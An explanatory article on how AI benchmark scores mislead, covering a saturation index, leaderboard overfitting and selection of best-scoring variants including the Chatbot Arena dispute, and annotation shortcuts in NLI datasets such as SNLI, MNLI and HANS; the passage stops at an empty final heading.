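1. The two variance terms are 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256.
2. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so SE = √(0.0256 / 22.4) = 0.034.
3. The gap is 0.010, so R = 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30.
4. S = e^(−0.30²), or about 0.92, which is very high saturation.

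Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n in their standard error, whereas the usual formula divides by n. They chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results, but it makes 500 problems count as only about 22. With the usual formula, SE for MATH-500 falls to 0.007 and S to 0.14, which they class as low saturation.

This choice affects most of their results. When they switched to the usual formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

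The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the top models score about 79% on it.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. They then added benchmarks of missing types, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 include GLUE, SuperGLUE, HumanEval and SWE-bench. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, answer format and other properties.

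Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. The published examples use scores from 2025 models, so some of the other benchmarks may have become saturated since.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that included all the properties. The number of citations made no significant difference after accounting for age.

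The other consistent predictor was test set size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This result comes partly from the formula, because a larger n lowers SE and so the same gap between models gives a lower index. Larger tests do separate models more precisely, but the correlation is not independent evidence that they do.

Akhtar and colleagues report that hiding test data does not prevent saturation. Public and private benchmarks had similar scores, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Models also outscored people on GLUE in little over a year, even though the organisers kept the answers to four tasks secret. Secret answers make cheating harder, but models can still get better at the task, and teams can still tune them through repeated submissions.

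The study also concludes that benchmarks written or selected by experts last longer than those made by crowd workers. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated at similar ages, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. However, the crowd-made benchmarks were older on average, and a sample of 60 is small for separating the effects of age and authorship. Expert authorship also does not always prevent saturation, since the researchers class MATH-500 as expert-made.

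Several other design choices made no clear difference. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as those with free-form answers. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

### Two readings of a ceiling

When the best scores stop rising, the models may have mastered the task, in which case saturation is good news, as Akhtar and colleagues stress. The remaining errors may instead come from mistakes in the benchmark. If 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of those mistakes.

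On COPA, SuperGLUE's cause-and-effect task, the five leading systems in 2023 scored between 97.4 and 99.4. Models have clearly learned to do this task, though that may not mean they can reason about causes in general.

On WiC, the same five systems scored between 77.1 and 77.7. This gives an index of 0.996, or 0.87 with the usual formula for the standard error, so the test no longer separated them. Yet each system disagreed with the official labels on more than a fifth of the items. People scored only slightly higher, at 80.0, and the people in Copenhagen disputed some of the labels. WiC's ceiling therefore probably depends a good deal on how finely dictionaries divide the senses of a word.

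Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a theoretical account of such ceilings. Let X be the input and Y the expected answer. The highest reliability any model can reach is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. In arithmetic the problem fully determines the answer, so R* is 1. If a question is ambiguous and the dataset accepts only one reading, R* is below 1, and a larger model cannot raise it. Extra context can help if it settles which reading the questioner meant, but not if the answer is a matter of taste.

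Majumdar applied the saturation index to several kinds of benchmark and found a pattern that fits this account. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering datasets with more ambiguous items, were also highly saturated, but their top scores were much lower. A weakness shared by the models of the time could also produce this pattern.

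A more direct check is to have experts review the items that the best models get wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI found that the tests rejected working solutions for many of the tasks that models often failed.

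## What competition for rank does to scores

A team that sees its score on a leaderboard can change its model and submit again. In *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe this as a sequential game in which every entrant immediately sees the others' moves. They designed leaderboards for MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search data, and warn that each submission leaks information about the hidden test set.

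Competition can raise the top score without making any model better. The leader may just be the luckiest of many entrants, or a team may use its scores to work out the hidden answers.

### The luckiest of 100 models

Suppose 100 teams enter models that would each get 90% of items right in the long run, and the test has 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) = 0.0095

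or 0.95 points. Let F(x) be the chance that one model scores x or less. If the models' mistakes are independent, the chance that all m models score x or less is F(x)^m, and this gives the distribution of the top score. For 100 models, its average is about 2.5 standard errors above the truth.

| Equally good models | Expected top score, in standard errors above 90% | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|
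| 1 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93.1 |

If the organisers tested the winner on 1,000 new items, it would score 90 on average, 2.4 points lower than before, because its first score was high by chance. The drop could be mistaken for overfitting.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives a more extreme example. A program that guesses 20 flips of a fair coin has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 people each enter such a program, there is an 18% chance that at least one program will reach that score and seem able to predict coin flips.

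Real entrants differ in ability, so a leader is usually better than average as well as lucky. Its score still overestimates, on average, how well it will do on new items.

### Why similar models reduce the effect

Models' mistakes are not independent, because teams use similar designs and train on the same data. An easy set of items raises all their scores together, so only luck that the models do not share can put one of them ahead. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' mistakes, the leader's expected excess in the example is

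√(1 − ρ) × 2.51 × 0.95 points

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 models on ImageNet, an image recognition test with 50,000 items. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced 62%. This implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes, which would reduce the leader's excess from 2.4 points to 1.5.

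Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on those 50,000 items and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of its true value. The standard calculation gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity between the models gives about four times as many. Both figures assume that the researchers chose all the models before seeing any scores.

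### Learning the hidden answers from scores

When a leaderboard team uses one score to design its next submission, its later models depend partly on the test items and may improve only on those items. This is called **adaptive overfitting**.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no model at all. On a test with yes-or-no answers, it works as follows:

1. The team submits many lists of random answers.
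2. It keeps the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, it submits the majority answer from those lists.

Each list of answers the method keeps matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k lists and n items, the gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), but the method still gets 50% on new items.

Submission limits slow attacks that use leaderboard scores to refine guesses, but don't prevent them. On RTE, which has 3,000 test items, a year of refining random guesses this way would raise accuracy to about 61% at GLUE's limit of two submissions a day, and to about 53.5% at SuperGLUE's limit of 72 a year. A more capable team could start with two good models and guess only on items where they disagree. With 300 such items, 72 submissions would be enough to score about one point above the two models' average.

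Blum and Hardt's solution is to tell teams less. Their **Ladder mechanism** handles each submission in three steps:

1. It scores the submission against the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

A team that submits random lists then rarely learns which ones did slightly better than chance. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), even if the team tries to exploit the system. With ordinary scores, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about (log k / n)^(1/2).

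But the Ladder also hides small, real improvements. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two differ on 40 of 1,000 items, the margin is √40 / 1000, or 0.63 points, so a gain of 0.6 points would not appear.

Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Only a few places in the top ten changed. They also compared the public top ten on 8,400 items not used for the public ranking. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the first, so most of the order at the top meant little under either system.

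Teams can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Like the Netflix Prize, Kaggle uses one part of its hidden answers for the public ranking during a contest and another, private part to determine the winner. If teams overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

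They found little overfitting. In the largest contest scored by accuracy, which had 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores were nearly the same. In two of the four largest, the public and private scores of the top 10% of submissions differed by about one point, but in one of these the private scores were higher.

Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly, and the other four had very little test data. One of those used recordings from only seven people, and another had 90 public test items. Some other contests had small gaps that were still larger than chance alone would explain, which may reflect mild overfitting.

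Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that a team that uses the test set only to check whether its new model clearly beats the old one behaves much as the Ladder would require. Similarity between models also helps. Researchers who rebuilt well-known image tests found that the models ranked in largely the same order as before.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. Their Kaggle data do not settle this, because Kaggle limits submissions and awards prizes on private scores, so its entrants have less opportunity and less reason to overfit than teams on a benchmark with a single ranking. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test items. Of GLUE's nine tasks, only QQP and MNLI have that many, and MNLI only with its two sections combined.

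### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set. A visitor types a request, two unnamed language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a language model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the Arena favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models. The team collected 5,864 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from university laboratories. These counts are approximate because models sometimes give wrong answers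 about their origin.

A company could test many model variants privately and publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage this gives. In a summary box, they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but in the main text and appendix they report about 50 points for 20. These figures are hard to reconcile. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires only about 27. Singh and colleagues explain the lower figure more fully, but it also depends on a spread they chose.

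They also tested the effect on the Arena itself by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also argue that companies with more models on the Arena collect more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 30%. To measure the value of this data, they trained three versions of a small model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena requests. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the one whose training data was 70% from the Arena won 49.9%. On MMLU,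 a multiple-choice test, the 70% version scored slightly lower than the one without Arena data, 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

### The operators' reply

LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024, and that any company may test as many variants as the system can handle. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine models were part of the study, and Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before the study.

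LMArena also rejects the estimate of 100 points, because the size of the gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical models, but their approximation is too high for this number of models. The best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so with their figure of 6.3 points for the noise in each score, the gain is about 14 points, which is closer to LMArena's estimate.

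LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap for the two scores of the model that Cohere entered twice. The scores are therefore no evidence of a difference in quality, but a company that publishes the better of two such scores still benefits from random variation.

LMArena argues that this kind of luck disappears as new visitors vote, so any lasting gain must come from a better model. It also sees helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose. The argument is strongest when the variants really differ. Suppose a company tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 6.3 points of noise in each measurement. The top-scoring variant will score about 47 points above the average, and about 43 of those points will reflect a real difference in what Arena visitors prefer.

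In that case, the published score is nearly accurate, but a competitor who enters only one model has had no variants to choose from. The stronger complaint against the Arena is therefore about unequal opportunity rather than false scores. It depends partly on whether smaller developers knew they could test many variants, which the two sides dispute.

LMArena is right that the training experiment does not measure the gain on the live leaderboard, because it used 500 fixed requests and an AI judge. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that training on Arena data helps a model answer similar requests.

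In an earlier reply, LMArena had said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not answer the main point, since a company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. LMArena has since said it will label a released model's score "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than ten variants at once. It also plans to mark the models it has retired.

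### What a rank leaves out

A model moves up a leaderboard only by passing another model, so even a large improvement may leave its rank unchanged. A tiny improvement may be enough for first place, which RoBERTa took on GLUE by 0.1 points. The computation needed to run several models for each task did not affect its rank.

Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky criticised language leaderboards in 2020 for putting accuracy ahead of qualities such as small size and fairness. On GLUE, for example, T5 and a version of MT-DNN about a thirtieth of its size score nearly the same, but T5 would cost a company much more to run. A model's rank also doesn't reflect how well it handles misspelled words or rephrased questions unless the test includes them.

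Even the choice of accuracy measure can change the winner. Møllersen and Holsbø cite a 2016 contest on detecting melanoma in which the order of the top places changed completely depending on which of five measures was used. A leaderboard could show cost, speed and robustness in separate columns and let users sort by what they need. That would make it harder to name a single winner, and having a single winner is part of a leaderboard's appeal to the companies that enter.

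Rankings also influence what teams work on. On GLUE, teams developed special methods for the tiny WNLI task and turned QNLI into an easier ranking problem. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025), developers of models such as Google's Gemma have trained on Arena conversations to improve their Arena scores. In November 2024, Google took first place on the Arena, lost it to OpenAI six days later and regained it the next day with another model. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies had several variants ready, because developing a new model takes longer than a week.

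These examples do not show how much research the rankings have redirected, or whether the teams would otherwise have done more useful work. GLUE also rewarded pretraining, which proved valuable far beyond the benchmark's nine tasks.

Benchmark scores also influence buyers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which found that the scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

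### Rules for reporting scores

The simplest proposal is to publish error bars and treat models as tied when the data can't separate them. Chatbot Arena already accounts for margins of error in its ranks. Under this rule, RoBERTa and XLNet would probably have shared first place on GLUE. When models answer the same items, the error bar should be for the difference between their scores, because separate error bars can hide a real lead.

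Ordinary error bars do not correct for selection. In the example with 100 equally good models, the leader scores about 92.4, and its 95% interval runs from about 90.8 to 94.0, which excludes the true value of 90. Readers need to know how many models competed. Møllersen and Holsbø recommend estimating the expected performance of the best model instead of reporting the highest score.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish the score of every variant that a company tests and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. These changes would stop companies from hiding weak results and let readers account for the number of attempts. They would not cover variants that a company compares on its own computers, and a company could still try to enter models through partners.

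Organisers can also keep a second set of answers for a single final test, as Kaggle does. This protects the final score from adaptive overfitting, but a permanent leaderboard has no closing date, so its organisers would need new items for each round.

Some companies keep the whole test private, which makes it harder to train on the questions. But Bansal and Maini point out that a company may sell training data to the same developers whose models it ranks. To simulate this, they trained one copy of a model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 61% of cases, and GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy in only 49%.

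Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators disclose their financial ties. Disclosure would alert readers to a possible conflict of interest but would not remove the bias, which appeared in Bansal and Maini's experiment without any intent to favour a customer. The judges in the experiment were AI systems, so human experts may be more or less biased.

Ganhotra proposes a broader rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Organisers would publish how they reviewed the tasks and what they removed, any requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions omit, and what they did to keep answers out of training data. They would also report a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

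Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing the tasks or how it had checked them.

An audit trail would help a buyer see whether a score of 70% comes from sound tasks or from tasks with known faults. It would not correct for luck or for choosing the best variant unless it also listed every attempt, and it would help only if readers acted on it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already mention signs of memorised test problems in the footnotes to their announcements but still advertise the scores.

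## Shortcuts in language datasets

Ordinary training can inflate a benchmark score without anyone intending it, because it rewards whatever predicts the labels. A **shortcut** is a rule that predicts a benchmark's labels without performing the intended task. Many shortcuts rely on **annotation artifacts**, patterns that people leave in a dataset when they write or label it and that reveal the labels. Organisers usually make the test set the same way as the training set, so it contains the same patterns, and a model that relies on them still scores well.

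### How writers' habits become clues

The best-studied artifacts come from natural language inference (NLI). SNLI's crowd workers, like MNLI's, read a premise and wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradicting hypothesis. SNLI's premises were image captions.

The SNLI instructions gave workers an example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers across the dataset often used the same methods, replacing a specific word with a general one to make an entailed sentence and adding a purpose or cause to make a neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most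 strongly associated with entailment, so the example probably influenced what the workers wrote.

An easy way to write a contradiction is to deny the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of turning "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". In the data it analyses, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction. Another way is to say that the person is asleep, which rules out almost any activity a photograph might show.

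Sentence length is also a clue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

The word "nobody" rarely appears in entailed sentences, so a model can learn to rule out entailment when it sees the word, without comparing the two sentences. This doesn't make the labels wrong. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption.

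### Predicting the label without the premise

In 2018, two groups tested for such clues by hiding the premise. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a program that sees only one should do little better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the words in order.

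| Dataset | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched genres | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 (development set) |
| MNLI, mismatched genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 (development set) |

Both classifiers scored roughly twice the baseline on SNLI. MNLI has weaker clues, perhaps because its premises are more varied. The classifiers did almost as well on the mismatched genres as on the matched ones, so testing on the mismatched section does little to guard against artifacts.

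Poliak and colleagues tested their network on ten NLI datasets, and it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them. It gave every item the same label on the other four. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label.

Some clues involved whole sentences rather than single words. In FN+, a dataset made by swapping words for possible paraphrases, bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others. The network could apparently predict entailment partly from whether the hypothesis was grammatical.

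On SPR, a dataset about the roles of people and things in events, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for a model that saw both sentences. But some of its success came from reasonable background knowledge. For example, it labelled the claim that "experts" were sentient as true and the same claim about a "campaign" as false. A high hypothesis-only score means that the premise is often unnecessary, but the reason may not be an artifact.

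### Measuring how much a word gives away

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w points to a label l by the share of hypotheses containing w that have that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In their SNLI counts, "sleeping" occurs 108 times and has a score of 0.88 for contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l)) ]

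The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word w and a label l equals log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ], which compares the label's frequency among sentences containing the word with its frequency overall. In SNLI, 88% of the sentences containing "sleeping" are labelled contradiction, compared with about a third of all pairs, so the PMI is log [ 0.88 / (1/3) ], or about 0.97 with natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 would mean that the label is as frequent among sentences with the word as it is overall.

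Rare words can get high scores by chance. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of about 1.10, higher than that of "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. If each of the rare word's three label counts goes up by 100, its share of contradictions becomes 105/305 and its PMI falls to about 0.03.

The five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI each occur in no more than 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier must therefore be combining many small clues, so organisers could not fix the dataset by banning a handful of words.

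### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. They tested three strong models of the time, all of which read both sentences.

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
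| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

These scores are dated, since all three models predate BERT, but they suggest that overall accuracy had made NLI models look better than they were. The models still scored well above chance on the hard items, where fastText's score is zero by definition, so they were also using the premise.

Wang and colleagues applied the same test to their GLUE diagnostic set, in which the sentences in each pair differ by only a few words. They trained one fastText classifier on SNLI hypotheses and another on MNLI hypotheses. The two scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, near chance and below the 42% from always answering "entailment". The habits of SNLI and MNLI writers therefore do not help predict the diagnostic answers. The test could not detect clues peculiar to the diagnostic set, because neither classifier had trained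 on it. The result also does not apply to the GLUE score, which includes MNLI and excludes the diagnostic set.

### Word overlap and HANS

Some shortcuts use both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect them. For example, a model might answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MNLI training pairs with this kind of overlap in which the rule gives the right label and 261 in which it does not. The rule is therefore right for 89% of these pairs.

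McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around this rule and two narrower versions of it. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The rules give the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows an example where each rule fails and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
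|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| a complete grammatical part of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

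Guessing would score 50% in every column. The same BERT model scored 84% on MNLI but failed every time on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The three older models in the study scored at most 11% on any group of examples that break the rules.

The unusual sentences do not explain BERT's result. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% accuracy. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 for failing simple control questions. However, the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas almost all of BERT's errors were non-entailed pairs that it labelled as entailed, as expected if it followed the overlap rules.

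HANS measures how a model handles cases where the shortcut rules give the wrong answer, which are far more common in HANS than in MNLI. Relying on these rules might do little harm in an application where such cases are rare, but could do serious harm in one that must keep track of who did what to whom.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports similar results for another BERT model trained on MNLI, which scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. BERT's weakness is therefore well established, though BERT is an old model.

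### Contrast sets and two tests outside NLI

HANS targets rules that its makers suspected in advance. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a more general check. An expert makes small edits to a test item, usually changing the right answer, and the edited versions form a **contrast set**. Because most of the wording stays the same, clues in the original text now point to the wrong answer. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

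"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" describes small edits to test examples from ten datasets, none of them an NLI dataset. The edits usually change the correct label. In one negative film review from IMDb, changing "The premise is promising" to "The premise is perfect", along with similar edits elsewhere, made the review positive.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
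|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Each IMDb set contains an original review and an edited one with the opposite label. If BERT, the model tested, was as accurate on these originals as on the whole test set, the figures imply that it almost never got both versions wrong. When it failed on a pair, it must nearly always have given both reviews the same label despite the edit.

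The 15-point fall on BoolQ is relevant to SuperGLUE because BoolQ is one of its eight tasks, but the figure is imprecise because it comes from only 339 edited examples in 70 sets. Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the edits had simply made items harder. On IMDb, people scored 94.3 before the edits and 93.9 after them. On Quoref, which tests tracking people and things through a passage, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder items may explain some of the model's drop.

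The Story Cloze test had a flaw like the one in SNLI. A model is given a four-sentence story and must choose between two endings. Poliak and colleagues cite a 2017 system that chose by the endings' writing style alone, yet achieved the best result at the time. People had evidently written the wrong endings in a slightly different style from the right ones.

### What a flawed dataset says about a model

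A successful hypothesis-only classifier proves that a dataset contains clues, but not that a particular model with access to both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that NLI models do rely on them heavily, citing the gap between their scores on easy and hard items. However, the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, such as subtler meanings or doubtful labels.

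*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) raises a related objection, that a model may get an easy item right by using the premise properly, even when the hypothesis alone would have been enough. The study therefore gave models premises that carried no useful information and measured how far their answers still followed the hypothesis. RoBERTa showed a gap of 23.3 points, which the study takes as an estimate of its bias, and did worse than random guessing on the hard hypotheses. Two systems that compare the hypothesis with pictures generated from the premise stayed close to random on the hard hypotheses. The RoBERTa result is better evidence against the model than a separate classifier's score, because it comes from RoBERTa's own behaviour.

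A dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. Such a classifier cannot detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, and a stronger one might find clues that a weak one misses. Contrast sets have the same limitation. Gardner and colleagues say that these sets can reveal that a model has not learned a distinction, but a perfect score cannot confirm that it has, because nobody can write every possible edit.

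### What larger models changed

BERT-era models could learn the writers' habits from the many examples used in fine-tuning, but testers usually just prompt newer models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), for instance, uses prompts with either no solved examples or five, chosen to balance the labels. A model can learn much less about a dataset's quirks from five examples than from fine-tuning.

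Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from Meta's Llama 3.1 series and Mistral on five NLI benchmarks, including SNLI, MNLI and HANS. The models did poorly on all but one benchmark when given no solved examples, but improved sharply when given a few, with the best scores on some benchmarks reaching 80–90%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues found no sign that test items in the pretraining text had raised the scores of two models they trained themselves.

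They also read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model. By 2024, the remaining errors on MNLI probably reflected disputed labels more than shortcuts, at least for that model.

Those models are no longer current, and newer results on the same tests are scarce. Madaan and colleagues noted that among papers announcing major language models, only GPT-3's reported an NLI score. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an F1 of 87.2 on normal items and 76.9 on hard ones. Without the premise, the model scored 23.6 and 27.9, below the 33.3 expected from guessing.

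This confirms that Gemma 3 needed the premise to do well, but it is weaker evidence that the dataset has no artifacts. The experiment appears to have prompted the model instead of training it on SEA-NLI hypotheses, so the model had no chance to learn the writers' habits. A very low F1 can also result from giving nearly every item the same label. With three equally common labels, always answering "neutral" gives an average F1 of about 17.

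### Removing the clues after collection

The simplest repair is to delete the easy items, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that this creates new artifacts. If organisers remove every contradiction containing "no", the remaining sentences with that word are all entailed or neutral, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Filtering can also remove examples of valid inferences that a model should learn. For example, "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

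Another fix is to add training examples where the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI's 392,702. BERT then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn these distinctions, but MNLI alone had too few examples that required them.

This repair worked less reliably on sentence types left out of the added examples. BERT's accuracy on one omitted type, a kind of non-entailed relative clause, still rose from 1% to 93%, but its accuracy on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had probably learned another shortcut, rejecting all passives, because the added examples still included passives that were not entailed.

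Researchers can also change the training method. UNMASK searches for shortcuts automatically, then applies product of experts, which gives a model less credit for answers that a shortcut already predicts. This raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8% but lowered its MNLI score from 84.6% to 83.7%, so a leaderboard based on MNLI would show the repaired model as slightly worse. The gain was also uneven. On non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, accuracy averaged 54.3% over three training runs, with a reported spread of 18.9 points.

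### Writing examples to defeat a model

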